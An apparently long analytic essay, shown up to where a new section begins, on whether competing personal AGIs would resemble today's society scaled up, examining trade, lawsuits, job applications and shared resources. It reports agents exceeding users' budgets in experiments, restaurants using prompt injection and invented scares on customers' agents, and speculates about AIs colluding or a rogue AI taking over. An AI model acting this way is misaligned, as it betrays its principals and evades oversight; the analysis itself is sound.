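# Would a World of Competing Personal AGIs Resemble Today's Society Scaled Up?

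## The two claims and what keeps competition between people tolerable

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with only occasional instruction from a person. A personal AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an agent about as capable as a skilled human, or more so, that acts for one person or one small firm, called its principal. Developers who expect such agents to far exceed human skill call them personal superintelligence.

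Two large AI companies plan to give everyone a personal AGI. *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June 2026 by OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), sets the company the goals of an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. Mark Zuckerberg's open letter for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, followed on 10 August. It describes an agent that knows its owner's goals and works around the clock on the owner's health, career, finances and relationships. Meta would offer a free version to billions of people and auction extra computing power to those who want to pay.

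The safety claims behind the two plans differ somewhat. Altman and Pachocki hold that concentrated power makes a society fragile and that shared power makes it resilient, meaning better able to foresee, withstand and recover from the disruptions that AI causes. They compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. They also want an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when safety work falls behind. Zuckerberg relies more heavily on the agents themselves, which he thinks would hold one another in check much as people and firms do now. Whether a world of personal AGIs would resemble today's society scaled up depends largely on how good that comparison with people and firms is.

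### The balance-of-power argument

The argument in Zuckerberg's letter has five steps:

1. People's values and interests conflict, and no technical method can satisfy all of them at once.
2. A single superintelligence would therefore have to favour some people's values over others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, and the results are good on the whole.
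4. Agents that pursue their principals' goals will check one another in the same way.
5. The safest course is therefore to give superintelligent agents to as many people and businesses as possible.

Zuckerberg's point about conflicting values doesn't fully support his conclusion, because a constitution also ranks some people's values above others', and most people manage to live under one. A better argument against a singleton, a single actor (human or AI) that can overrule all others, is that nobody could correct its mistakes. Zuckerberg comes close to this argument when he observes that hoping an absolute power will be benevolent has gone badly in the past.

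His claim that competing interests check one another assumes a public authority stronger than the private parties. He writes in the Meta letter that in a free society, police and armies have more weapons and gather more intelligence than private people do, and that society must make sure defenders always have the greater power and resources. Critics who imagine agents fighting one another with no police are therefore not addressing his claim.

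The argument depends almost entirely on the step from people to agents. Zuckerberg supports this step by analogy, saying that the agents will "check and compete with each other in the ways our natural economy behaves". He also requires user alignment, which means that an agent reliably pursues its user's goals, whatever their effect on others (he allows for some legal and safety limits). He expects the market to produce this alignment, because people will not give sensitive tasks to agents they distrust. He reasons that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests.

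Popularity is weak evidence for that. Users can judge an agent by the errands they watch it run, but they are much less able to judge what it would do in a rare, high-stakes situation. A satisfied user also has no reason to complain about an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the deal. If an agent saves its user money by legally shifting a risk onto the neighbours, it has done exactly what user alignment requires.

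### From Hotz to Naam

The argument is older than either company's plan. George Hotz, a programmer known for hacking the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, made it in two public debates in 2023. In the debate with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, he said he did not mind living among superintelligences but did mind the prospect of one person or a small group having one while he had none. He compared that situation to a chicken farm, where one farmer rules many chickens because he is smarter than they are. If many people had powerful AI, Hotz expected something like today's society with a higher general level of power, which is the "scaled up" view.

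Hotz argued that thousands of inconsistent AIs with different aims would never agree on anything as specific as getting rid of humanity, whether or not they were good. His argument did require power to stay spread out, and he was willing to support a rule against any one organisation holding more than a certain share of the world's computing power. He thought 51 percent was plainly too much and suggested 20 percent as a possible limit. Leahy found it strange that adding more actors, with more energy, to an unstable world should make it stable. He also thought that superintelligences might fight or bargain among themselves and leave people out.

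The other debate was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), described their disagreement the next day in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*. They disagreed about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Yudkowsky thought superintelligent AIs would find a way to cooperate in a single round. Hotz was 99 percent sure that complex real-world systems with limited time could not.

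Hotz's world is safe partly because its AIs are bad at trusting one another. AIs that can make trustworthy deals with each other can also collude, which means cooperating against the interests of their principals or of third parties.

Hotz also took comfort from how slowly he expected machines to catch up with people. By his estimate, the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of computing power (a zettaflop is a billion trillion operations a second) and the world's human brains had 160,000. Machines needed 16 doublings to catch up, at roughly four years each, or more than sixty years in total. Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within the next few years, so today's advocates cannot rely on a slow transition as Hotz did, whether or not his figures are right.

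In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcaster Liron Shapira debated Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who expects recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one, within a year. Narayanan still puts the chance of doom by 2050 at zero. He thinks AI has many competing players, and that a market in which somebody has to pay for every data centre will keep any one AI from taking control of the future. He also gives a 5 percent chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by then, so his estimate of zero depends a good deal on what he counts as doom.

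The most developed case for many AIs comes from Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction author. He contrasts two visions of safety. In the Singleton vision, trustworthy people build one extremely powerful AI and design it impeccably. In the Plural vision, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from the resilience of a decentralised system. Naam thinks history supports pluralism, since plural societies have done the most for welfare and freedom, while concentrated power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. He argues that anyone who says AI is different must prove it, and that hypotheticals are not enough. One reader commented on the essay that diversity is not good in itself, giving a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a counterexample.

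In an interview in *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) rejects the comparison with weapons and groups AI with the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone. He recalls a papal bull of 1501 which held that the Church had to keep full control over the presses. He argues that several competing laboratories are much safer than one, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, improve matters further. He would like developers to have their AIs check each other. Asked what evidence would change his preference, he said he would have to believe "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

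That is a fair test of one danger, but it leaves out another, in which no single model could cause a catastrophe and the trouble comes from how a great many agents interact. His placing of the burden of proof has a similar gap. It works well against someone who proposes to build a singleton, but a critic can oppose the singleton too and still doubt that the history of plural human societies is a good guide to plural AI. Naam and Zuckerberg make the analogy, so it is reasonable to ask them how they justify it.

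### The counterclaim

The critics claim that competition between people stays tolerable because of particular facts about people, and that AI agents change some of those facts. Where agents do so, the critics argue, the record of human competition is no longer good evidence of what competition between agents would be like.

This removes a reason for confidence, but it is not a reason to expect disaster, since some of the facts that change might change for the better. It also doesn't weaken the comparative case for pluralism, because a world of competing agents could be quite unlike today's society and still be preferable to a singleton.

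The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks the comparison between rogue AIs and human criminals holds only under certain conditions. Every society contains criminals and sociopaths, and a well-run one keeps them from dominating it. He argues that a world with many AIs could restrain a rogue AI in the same way, so long as enough of the others are aligned and the offence-defence balance is even or favours defence. (That balance compares the resources an attacker needs to do harm with those a defender needs to prevent it.) If offence is heavily favoured, a single misaligned system might do immense damage or take over.

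He also worries about a slower problem. An AI that spends part of its effort on helping people may lose ground to one that spends all of it on its own growth, and over many rounds competition would then favour the AIs that care least about people. In a December 2025 talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren (2026) returned to how human values might survive among many competing AIs.

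### One AI, a few, or billions

How the agents would behave depends on how many of them there really are, and Beren separates three cases: a singleton, what he calls an AI oligopoly, with a few distinct AIs in a fairly stable rivalry, and a "fully diluted" world with an almost unlimited number of AIs, which might trade in an orderly market or multiply until resources run short. The oligopoly and the diluted world are both multipolar, meaning that several or many actors hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. Game theory suits the oligopoly, where a few players watch each other's moves, while economics and evolutionary theory suit the diluted world, where the population is too large for any single member to matter.

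It is unclear whether personal AGIs would amount to many competitors or only a few. Suppose five companies each train a base model and run many separate agents from it, and eight billion people each have one of these agents. There are eight billion competitors if we count the people the agents act for, but only five if we count the models. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo leaned towards the smaller count. He said that with only a handful of superintelligent systems, those few minds would effectively control everything, from the robot armies to the information people see.

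Probably neither count is right for all purposes. When an agent picks a holiday or negotiates rent, its principal's wishes determine most of what it does. When it meets a situation its principal never thought about, such as an odd proposal from another agent, the training it shares with a billion others may determine what it does. In the Meta letter, Zuckerberg says variety among laboratories would further strengthen a balance already in place, but if the number of models is what matters, most of that balance depends on the variety.

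A stable balance need not be pleasant. Beren expects coalitions to form against any AI that gets ahead, just as players in multiplayer strategy games gang up on the leader. The alliances in such games usually settle into two nearly equal blocs that spend the rest of the game at war. He notes that real AIs, unlike the players, could gain by agreeing to divide resources. But the example shows that the lack of an outright winner isn't enough to make a world of competing AGIs resemble today's society.

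### Seven conditions

Three philosophers worked on versions of the question of which facts about people keep competition between them tolerable, long before anyone needed to ask it about software.

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), began from the premise that people are roughly equal, since even the strongest person can be killed by a weaker one acting by stealth or with the help of others. He argued that equals who want the same things and distrust each other will fight unless a common power keeps them all in awe. Their equality gives them all a reason to want such a power, because nobody can be safe by his own strength. Hobbes therefore recommended a sovereign rather than a balance of power.

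In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that rules about property and fair dealing are useful when goods are moderately scarce and people are moderately generous. Philosophers now call these conditions the circumstances of justice. Hume also imagined creatures living among us who can reason but are too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice would not apply. People who live among much more capable agents might be in the position of those creatures.

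H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), listed five plain facts that explain why all workable legal systems share some rules, which he called the "minimum content of natural law". People are vulnerable to violence. They are approximately equal in strength and wits, and even the strongest has to sleep. Their altruism is limited, and so are their resources, their understanding and their strength of will. Hart stressed that these facts could have been otherwise. If people had shells that made them practically immune to attack, rules against violence would lose much of their point. The critics' case against the balance-of-power argument depends on the same idea, that rules that fit one set of facts may not fit another.

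The list below adapts the three writers' facts to competition between agents. It also adds two, separate errors and slow conflict, that writers about human beings could mostly take for granted.

1. Effort is costly. Suing a neighbour, applying for two hundred jobs or composing a convincing fraud takes hours that a person could spend on something else, so people pass up most of their chances to make trouble. This is Hart's point about limited resources, applied to time and attention.

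2. People can bind themselves only imperfectly. A commitment is a way of binding oneself in advance to an action so that others believe it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) Hume described two farmers who would both gain by helping with each other's harvest, and who both lose their crops because neither trusts the other to return the favour. The weakness has its uses, since extortion and criminal pacts also run on believable promises.

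3. One person's harm is bounded. Hobbes's equality means that almost anyone can kill someone. Hardly anyone can kill a city, at least not without a great deal of help.

4. People err and conspire separately. A million drivers have their lapses of attention at different moments, and a plotter has to recruit accomplices one by one, any of whom may talk. Agents that share a base model could suffer correlated failure, in which many go wrong together from one cause, and they might find accomplices much more easily.

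5. Conflict is slow enough to correct. Most quarrels take days or years to do serious damage. Meanwhile friends, journalists, courts and voters have a chance to step in, and the people quarrelling have a chance to calm down.

6. Power needs many people's cooperation. Hume argued in his essay "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that force is always on the side of the governed, so that rulers have only opinion to support them. A tyrant needs soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, and they can refuse.

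7. Society can find and punish offenders. A person has one body, usually an address, and things he would hate to lose. Hart thought that organised punishment works within a country because no wrongdoer can match the combined strength of everybody else. He saw that it works far less well between states, which differ enormously in strength.

These conditions depend on each other. Punishment deters only if somebody can still punish the offender after his first act, so it requires that harm be bounded. Slow conflict gives people time to notice and repair many of their errors. A society might therefore cope with losing one of the seven conditions but be in serious difficulty after losing two, depending on which two. A condition can also weaken without disappearing. Agents that cut the effort of doing something to a tenth pose a different problem from agents that eliminate it.

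### What "scaled up" would mean

In a hypothetical town, people make 10,000 agreements a year, of which 100 end in quarrels, ten in court, and one in somebody's ruin. Everyone then gets an agent, and the number of agreements rises a hundredfold. If everything else rises with it, the town has 10,000 quarrels, 1,000 court cases, 100 people ruined, and a hundred times as many judges. Its society has scaled up, because the same kinds of events happen in the same proportions, and its existing institutions can handle the troubles with enough staff.

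A failure mode is new if it breaks those proportions. Court cases might rise a thousandfold while agreements only double and the number of judges stays the same. Or the average might stay the same while the events bunch together. An insurer that covers a thousand houses can easily pay for one burnt house a year, but not for a fire that burns all thousand in one night once in a thousand years, even though the average loss is the same.

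A change in these proportions can be an improvement. Zuckerberg hopes that giving everyone a superintelligent lawyer would make justice fairer, which would mean a larger share of wronged people winning their cases than do now. Keeping the proportions the same can also be harmful. If attempts at mass murder rose a hundredfold and the police still stopped the same fraction of them, the comparison with today's society would hold, but a hundred times as many attempts would succeed.

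## Trade, lawsuits and job applications when every side has an agent

Costly effort, the first of the seven conditions, prevents useful agreements as well as disputes. Suing a neighbour over noise takes evenings and possibly a solicitor, and so does negotiating with him, so someone unwilling to do one is usually unwilling to do the other. If personal agents do this work at almost no cost, people will make more bargains and bring more lawsuits. The comparison with today's society is most accurate for the bargains.

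### Bargains that people now forgo

The economist Ronald Coase explained in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) why the cost of making a deal matters. Suppose Anna earns $500 a month running a saw in her garage at weekends, and quiet is worth $300 a month to her neighbour Ben. If the law gives Ben a right to quiet, Anna can pay him $400 a month to put up with the noise, and both come out ahead. If the law gives Anna a right to make noise, Ben will offer her at most $300 a month to stop, and she will refuse. The saw runs either way because it is worth more to Anna than quiet is to Ben, and the law only determines whether she has to pay him.

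This works only if the deal creates more than it costs to arrange and enforce. When Ben holds the right, the deal creates $200 a month for them to share. If agreeing on terms and checking that both sides keep to them costs $250 a month, they won't bother, and the saw stays silent. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. An agent that cut them to $1 a month would make this deal worthwhile, along with every other deal that creates between $1 and $250 a month.

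Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, builds a political programme on this argument in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In one example, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent has posted a high price for diesel fumes on that street, so the truck's agent either pays the residents or picks another route. If a neighbour in labour needs the quickest road to hospital, the residents' agents waive the charge. A city council could hardly write a rule that detailed, and the residents could never negotiate with each passing driver themselves. Obadia (2026) likewise writes, in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, that AI is making coordination far easier.

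Some obstacles to a deal remain even when agents make negotiation easy. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, the last one to sign can demand most of the profit. Krier suggests that the owners pool their agents in a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest price he would accept, and the software turns the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier thinks owners then do best to answer honestly, because they all receive the same price and an inflated figure only risks losing the deal.

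That is right for most of the owners. But if everyone must consent and everyone receives the same sum, the sum has to satisfy the owner with the highest minimum, and he can raise his own payment by exaggerating that minimum. Krier also proposes taxing whatever price an owner claims, which would make exaggeration expensive but would also penalize an owner who really does value his house that much.

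Bargaining also needs settled starting rights, as Krier acknowledges. Somebody has to decide whether Ben has a right to quiet before Anna's agent can buy it from him. That decision affects more than who pays, since a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute just because he needs cash now. Krier would leave these rights to existing law and democratic politics.

Bargaining between agents can be hard when the legal rights involved are unsettled, as they are in copyright. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, report about 280 licensing deals between copyright holders and AI companies by April 2026. The best-known deals went to large publishers, including one with News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million. They propose that agents negotiate access, credit and payment for individual creators, for whom such negotiations now cost too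 much. But they also cite a count of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies, and the courts are still deciding when training a model on someone's work requires permission, so a novelist's agent can't yet be sure that AI companies need a license.

Many of the gains from easier negotiation would be more ordinary. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that people tend to settle quickly because their time is scarce. An agent mainly needs computing power, so it could start haggling over a summer rental more than a year ahead and keep many negotiations open at once. It could also keep its user out of phone contracts that make money because customers misjudge how much they will use their phones.

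Shahidi and colleagues don't assume that markets will improve overall. Firms might respond by making prices harder to compare, or use what an agent reveals about its user to charge that user more. Some people will also rely on agents that a shopping site lends to its visitors, which the paper calls "bowling-shoe" agents because bowling alleys lend shoes in the same way. Such an agent has detailed information about the site, but it may steer its user towards whatever the company wants to sell.

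### When agents trade with agents

Experiments with real AI models partially support this optimism. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 businesses. In one version, the businesses are Mexican restaurants. Each customer wants certain dishes and amenities, such as empanadas and live music, and values an order that has all of them at twice the average price of the dishes. An order that lacks any of them is worth nothing to the customer, who still pays for it.

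When the search system returned the three best-matching businesses to each agent, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best total result customers could get. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores the amenities. The customers' agents could learn things that weren't in the listings by asking the businesses' agents, which is roughly what the Coasean argument requires.

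When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 set to do little reasoning, and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few of the available businesses. All of them strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did.

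Bansal and colleagues suspect that the trouble with long lists comes from the limits of these agents and from the way they designed the market. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may handle a hundred restaurants easily. The preference for first offers would do more damage if it persisted, because a restaurant would gain more by investing in a faster agent than in a better cook.

In any one run, every customer in that market had the same model working for them. In real markets, some people will have better agents than others. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this difference by having nine models haggle over real electronic goods, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale cost. Every model played both roles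 against every other, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds. The budgets ran from a fifth above the retail price to a fifth below the wholesale cost, and at that lowest budget the agents should walk away.

The researchers compared strong and weak agents, using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong one and three older or smaller models as the weak ones. Weak sellers facing a strong buyer took in 7 to 14 percent less than DeepSeek-R1 did when it sold to itself. Weak buyers facing a strong seller paid 1 to 2 percent more. These are percentages of the price, so a seller with a thin margin would lose a much larger share of its profit. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive houses affect these figures far more than phones do.

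Some of the agents also disobeyed their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough that it might run on a user's own device, exceeded its user's budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with large budgets bargained less hard, and some told the seller how much they had to spend and then paid more than the retail price.

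In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. It recruited them in December 2025, gave each of them $100, and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded on the company's messaging system for a week without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The employees didn't know about this difference. Afterwards, they carried out the trades from one of the all-Opus markets in person.

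That market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, where the average price was about $20, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect, so people with Haiku couldn't make up for having the weaker model by giving it tougher instructions.

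Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, a modest difference in satisfaction is still possible. But participants had seen the results of all four markets when they answered, while someone selling a bicycle in ordinary life would have only one price and nothing to compare it with.

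This is a problem for the idea that competition will eliminate bad agents. Krier expects users to identify and abandon agents that serve them badly, and Zuckerberg makes a similar assumption about trust. But users can identify these agents only if somebody shows them what another agent would have achieved. A consumer organisation could have rival agents sell the same bicycle, as Anthropic did, and publish the results.

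But unequal agents don't make this kind of trade very different from trade today. House sellers already hire good and bad estate agents without knowing which they have. Both parties also have to agree to a sale, so the one with the weaker agent usually still gains something, and the loss is a few percent. This assumes that neither side can get better terms by threatening the other. If agents produce a hundred times as many of these slightly unequal deals, society also gets far more of the gains from trade.

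### If everyone has a superintelligent lawyer

In a lawsuit, unlike a sale, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the defendant has to take part. Zuckerberg hopes that giving everyone a superintelligent lawyer would make justice fairer, and he argues in the Meta letter that it would also make justice more efficient. He points out that if only one person had such a lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong.

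The economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of such contests in 1980. Several rivals compete for a prize worth V dollars, and each one's chance of winning is his share of the total spending. If one rival spends x and all of them together spend S, his expected gain is Vx/S − x. One more dollar raises his chance of winning by (S − x)/S², so he keeps spending until that extra chance is worth a dollar, when V(S − x)/S² = 1. With n identical rivals, S = nx, so each spends (n − 1)V/n².

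With two parties and a prize of $100,000, each spends $25,000, and neither can do better by changing its spending alone. A party that cut its spending to $10,000 would save $15,000, but its chance of winning would drop from 50 to 29 percent, which would lower its expected winnings by about $21,000. If both cut to $10,000, they would keep their even chances and save $15,000 each, but each would then be tempted to spend more.

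This result doesn't depend on the price of effort. If a page of legal argument costs $100, each party files 250 pages. If agents cut the price to $1, each party still spends $25,000 but files 25,000 pages, and their chances of winning remain even. The judge then has 50,000 pages to read instead of 500. At two minutes a page, that takes about 1,670 hours, most of a working year, instead of 17.

Cheaper lawyers don't necessarily make lawsuits cheaper, because the amount of work each side needs depends on how much the other side does. Krier writes that legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies tomorrow, and this may well be true of wills, contracts and other work that nobody opposes.

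Zuckerberg's argument is mostly about unequal lawyers, and the model supports it more in this case. Suppose a tenant sues a large landlord for $100,000. The tenant can afford only a bad lawyer, so she pays $400 for as much persuasion as the landlord gets for $100. The table shows what happens when both get agents that write equally good pages for $1. In the last two rows, the facts favour the tenant, which makes each of her pages three times as persuasive.

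| The facts | Cost of a page (tenant / landlord) | Tenant's chance of winning | Each side spends | Pages the judge must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced | $400 / $100 | 20% | $16,000 | 200 |
| Evenly balanced | $1 / $1 | 50% | $25,000 | 50,000 |
| Favour the tenant | $400 / $100 | 43% | $24,500 | about 300 |
| Favour the tenant | $1 / $1 | 75% | $18,750 | 37,500 |

Equal lawyers make the outcome fairer in both cases. The tenant's chance of winning now depends on the facts, and her lack of money no longer counts against her. In this model, each side spends the prize multiplied by its own chance of winning and by its opponent's, so evenly matched sides spend the most. Equal lawyers therefore save money when they turn a close case into a clear one and waste it when they do the reverse. Either way, the judge's workload rises enormously.

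There would probably be more cases, too. A claimant with an even chance of winning $100,000 can expect to come out $25,000 ahead after her costs, a quarter of the sum at stake. At that ratio, if starting a lawsuit costs $5,000 in fees and lost time, people with an even chance won't sue for less than $20,000. If it costs $50, they will sue for anything over $200. Some of these people have suffered real wrongs that they now have to put up with. Letting them sue is part of what Zuckerberg means by fairer justice, but it would also send more cases to the same courts.

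Agents might also keep many disputes out of court. In the $100,000 case, the claimant expects to gain $25,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $75,000, including his costs. Any settlement between those two figures is better for both of them, and two capable agents with the same documents might agree on one within minutes. It is hard to say whether easier settlement would reduce the courts' work by more than easier argument would add to it. Better lawyers should reduce disagreement about each side's chances, which is one reason people go to trial, but anger is another.

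### How courts could adapt

Tullock's model leaves out much that matters in real courts. It assumes that the two sides choose their spending at the same moment, can raise whatever money they need, and care only about the average result. More importantly, it assumes that twice as many pages carry twice as much weight, although judges get bored and notice repetition. If persuasive weight grew only with the square root of the number of pages, each side would spend $12,500 instead of $25,000. That amount also doesn't depend on what a page costs, so cheaper pages would lead to more of them even with a sceptical judge.

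In this model, making the loser pay the winner's costs increases spending once a case has begun. If the loser must reimburse half of the winner's costs, each side doubles its spending to $50,000 because it hopes to get some of the money back. If the loser must reimburse everything, a party pays nothing when it wins and can always improve its chances by spending more, so only the money the parties can raise limits their spending. The rule does discourage people from bringing weak cases, but a society that relied on it would probably need a firm cap on the costs that winners can recover.

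A page limit would protect the judge better than it protects the parties. If each side may file only 50 pages, its agent can draft a thousand versions, test them on a simulated judge, and file the best one. The parties would then compete on computing power instead of length. Shahidi and colleagues expect something like this in the market for agents. Where an agent's performance depends on computing power, its price could rise in proportion to the stakes, although they also expect the benefits of more computing power to diminish eventually.

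Alternatively, the court could charge $99 a page for its time. A page would again cost $100, and the two sides would again file 250 pages each. They would still spend $25,000 each, but $49,500 of the combined total would go to the court, which could use it to hire people to read the filings. However, a tenant with only $1,000 could afford just ten pages, and giving everyone a lawyer was supposed to stop money from deciding cases.

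A court could also use AI to read the filings. If AI reduces the work of reading as much as the work of writing, 50,000 pages would be no more of a burden than 500 were, and the court would be a scaled-up version of today's. Krier means something like this by automated dispute resolution. An AI that picked out the few facts that matter and ignored volume would do even better, because the parties would then have little reason to write so much.

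The parties' agents would start writing to influence the AI. Bansal and colleagues had restaurants in their simulated market try this on customers' agents, using invented awards, made-up health scares about competitors, and "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in a text so that an AI reading it will obey them. A legal brief has plenty of room for such tricks. A human judge who had to check the AI's summary against the originals would have to read the 50,000 pages after all, so the remedy depends on the AI resisting manipulation well enough for judges and losing parties to trust it.

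### Job applications

A vacancy is also a fixed prize, but it has many more rivals. Suppose a job is worth $10,000 more to each applicant than their next best option. By Tullock's formula, ten applicants would each spend $900 worth of effort, or $9,000 in total. A hundred applicants would each spend only $99 worth, but their total would be $9,900, almost all of what the winner gains.

Even so, any one applicant has good reason to use an agent. Shahidi and colleagues cite research by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton which found that jobseekers who had algorithmic help with their writing were more likely to be hired. Giving everyone such help wouldn't necessarily increase total hiring, because better writing doesn't create vacancies. Shahidi and colleagues warn that easily produced, customised applications may flood employers, who then have to spend more on screening and find it harder to pick the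 right person. They cite a *New York Times* report from June 2025 about employers overwhelmed by AI-generated résumés.

The effort of writing a job application also conveys information, which is mostly not true of legal briefs. Somebody who spends an afternoon tailoring a letter to one employer probably wants that job. Suppose 200 people are qualified for a vacancy and ten of them are keen. If only the keen ones write, the employer can read ten letters and meet ten keen people. If agents write excellent letters for all 200, an employer who reads ten at random will find, on average, only 0.5 from keen applicants. Every letter is honest and may be better than before, but the letters no longer help the employer choose.

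A reader of Krier's essay raised much the same objection in a comment. The reader argued that some transaction costs are useful because bearing them shows what people really want or can do, and that AI has already made it trivial to send out customised résumés in bulk. But the reader had recently tried an AI interviewer and was very impressed. Shahidi and colleagues also mention a study by Jabarian and Henkel in which jobseekers had better outcomes when an AI interviewed them than when a person did. If AI lets an employer interview all 200 applicants, the employer has less need for their letters.

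AI interviews may work well until applicants send agents to answer the questions or learn to manipulate the interviewer. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond to floods of applications and posts from agents by restoring some friction, such as a charge for each post on a social network, and by requiring proof that a person is real. A job site could add friction without charging money by letting each person mark five applications a month as priorities. A priority mark would again show an employer that the applicant was keen, and rich and poor applicants would get the same number of marks.

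A more ambitious idea is to replace applications with a matching procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each jobseeker ranks the jobs, and each employer ranks the jobseekers. Every jobseeker then proposes to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best proposals it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected jobseekers propose to their next choice, and this repeats until every jobseeker either has a place or has run out of jobs to propose to. At the end, no jobseeker and employer would both prefer each other to what they got. Jobseekers also gain nothing by lying about their preferences.

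Few markets use this procedure, because hardly anybody could rank a thousand jobs. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could work out such rankings from what people say and do. Jobseekers would then have no reason to send out hundreds of letters, and the labour market would work better than today's because agents had made the effort of ranking jobs so small. Employers would still have to rank the jobseekers, though, and the procedure doesn't give jobseekers a reason to be honest about their abilities. Agents would have a strong incentive to present their principals' qualifications as favourably as possible, so employers would need diplomas, tests or references that an agent couldn't embellish.

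### Resources that everyone can use

A judge's reading time and an employer's attention are shared resources. Each agent that uses them benefits its own principal and leaves a little less for everyone else. Shared water supplies and fisheries can be overused in the same way. In each case, the human effort needed to use the resource gives it some protection.

Suppose a hundred farms draw water from the same underground source. An extra hour of pumping at night earns a farm $10, but it lowers the water level, which costs every farm 30 cents, or $30 altogether. Most farmers don't bother to get up at night to pump. Their agents can run the pumps at any hour, and an agent with perfect user alignment will do so, since its farmer gains $9.70. When all hundred agents do the same, each farm earns $10 but loses $30.

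The farmers' agents could avoid this by bargaining, which takes them little time or effort. They could work out that everyone would be $20 better off without the extra hour of pumping, and agree to stop. But each farm would do even better if the others stopped and it didn't, so its agent has a reason to stay out of the agreement. Conditional promises help somewhat. An agent can offer to stop pumping provided that at least 90 others do, so its farmer loses nothing if too few join. Somebody would still have to enforce the agreement by reading the meters and imposing the fines.

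Krier takes encouragement from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied communities that successfully manage fisheries and forests by their own local rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements had clear limits on who could use the resource, people who watched the users, and penalties that began mildly and grew with repeated offences. Users are much harder to identify on a website or at a public complaints office than at a village fishing lake, because each visitor may be one of a thousand agents working for the same person. This makes identity one of the main problems that Shahidi and colleagues want market designers to solve.

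Jurcys and Fenwick expect markets run by software agents to fail through miscoordination, conflict and collusion, even where the agents have made bargaining cheap. They therefore want these markets supervised through legal rules, technical standards and an institution that can step in before the damage spreads.

Website owners have begun to manage the load on one shared resource, their servers. Agents can request far more pages than human readers do, and the site's owner pays for the extra traffic. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now lets owners charge automated visitors for access. Shahidi and colleagues see this as an application of the old economic principle that people should pay for the costs they impose on others. It works because a website has an owner who can set a price and turn away anyone who doesn't pay. A public court can't ration its time this way, because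 it is supposed to hear everyone with a genuine claim, including people who can't pay.

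## Threats, promises and escalation between agents

Anna and Ben can settle their quarrel over the saw because a court would hold either of them to the deal. Agents will also handle disputes where neither side can count on a court, such as those between people in different countries or anonymous accounts. One side may then try to get its way by hurting the other, perhaps by attacking its computers or driving away its customers. Whether they fight or settle depends a good deal on whether they can believe each other's promises and threats.

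The second of the seven conditions is that people are only moderately good at making themselves believed. Agents could become much better at this, which would help them keep the peace but also help them extort money and form pacts against outsiders.

### Why rational parties fight

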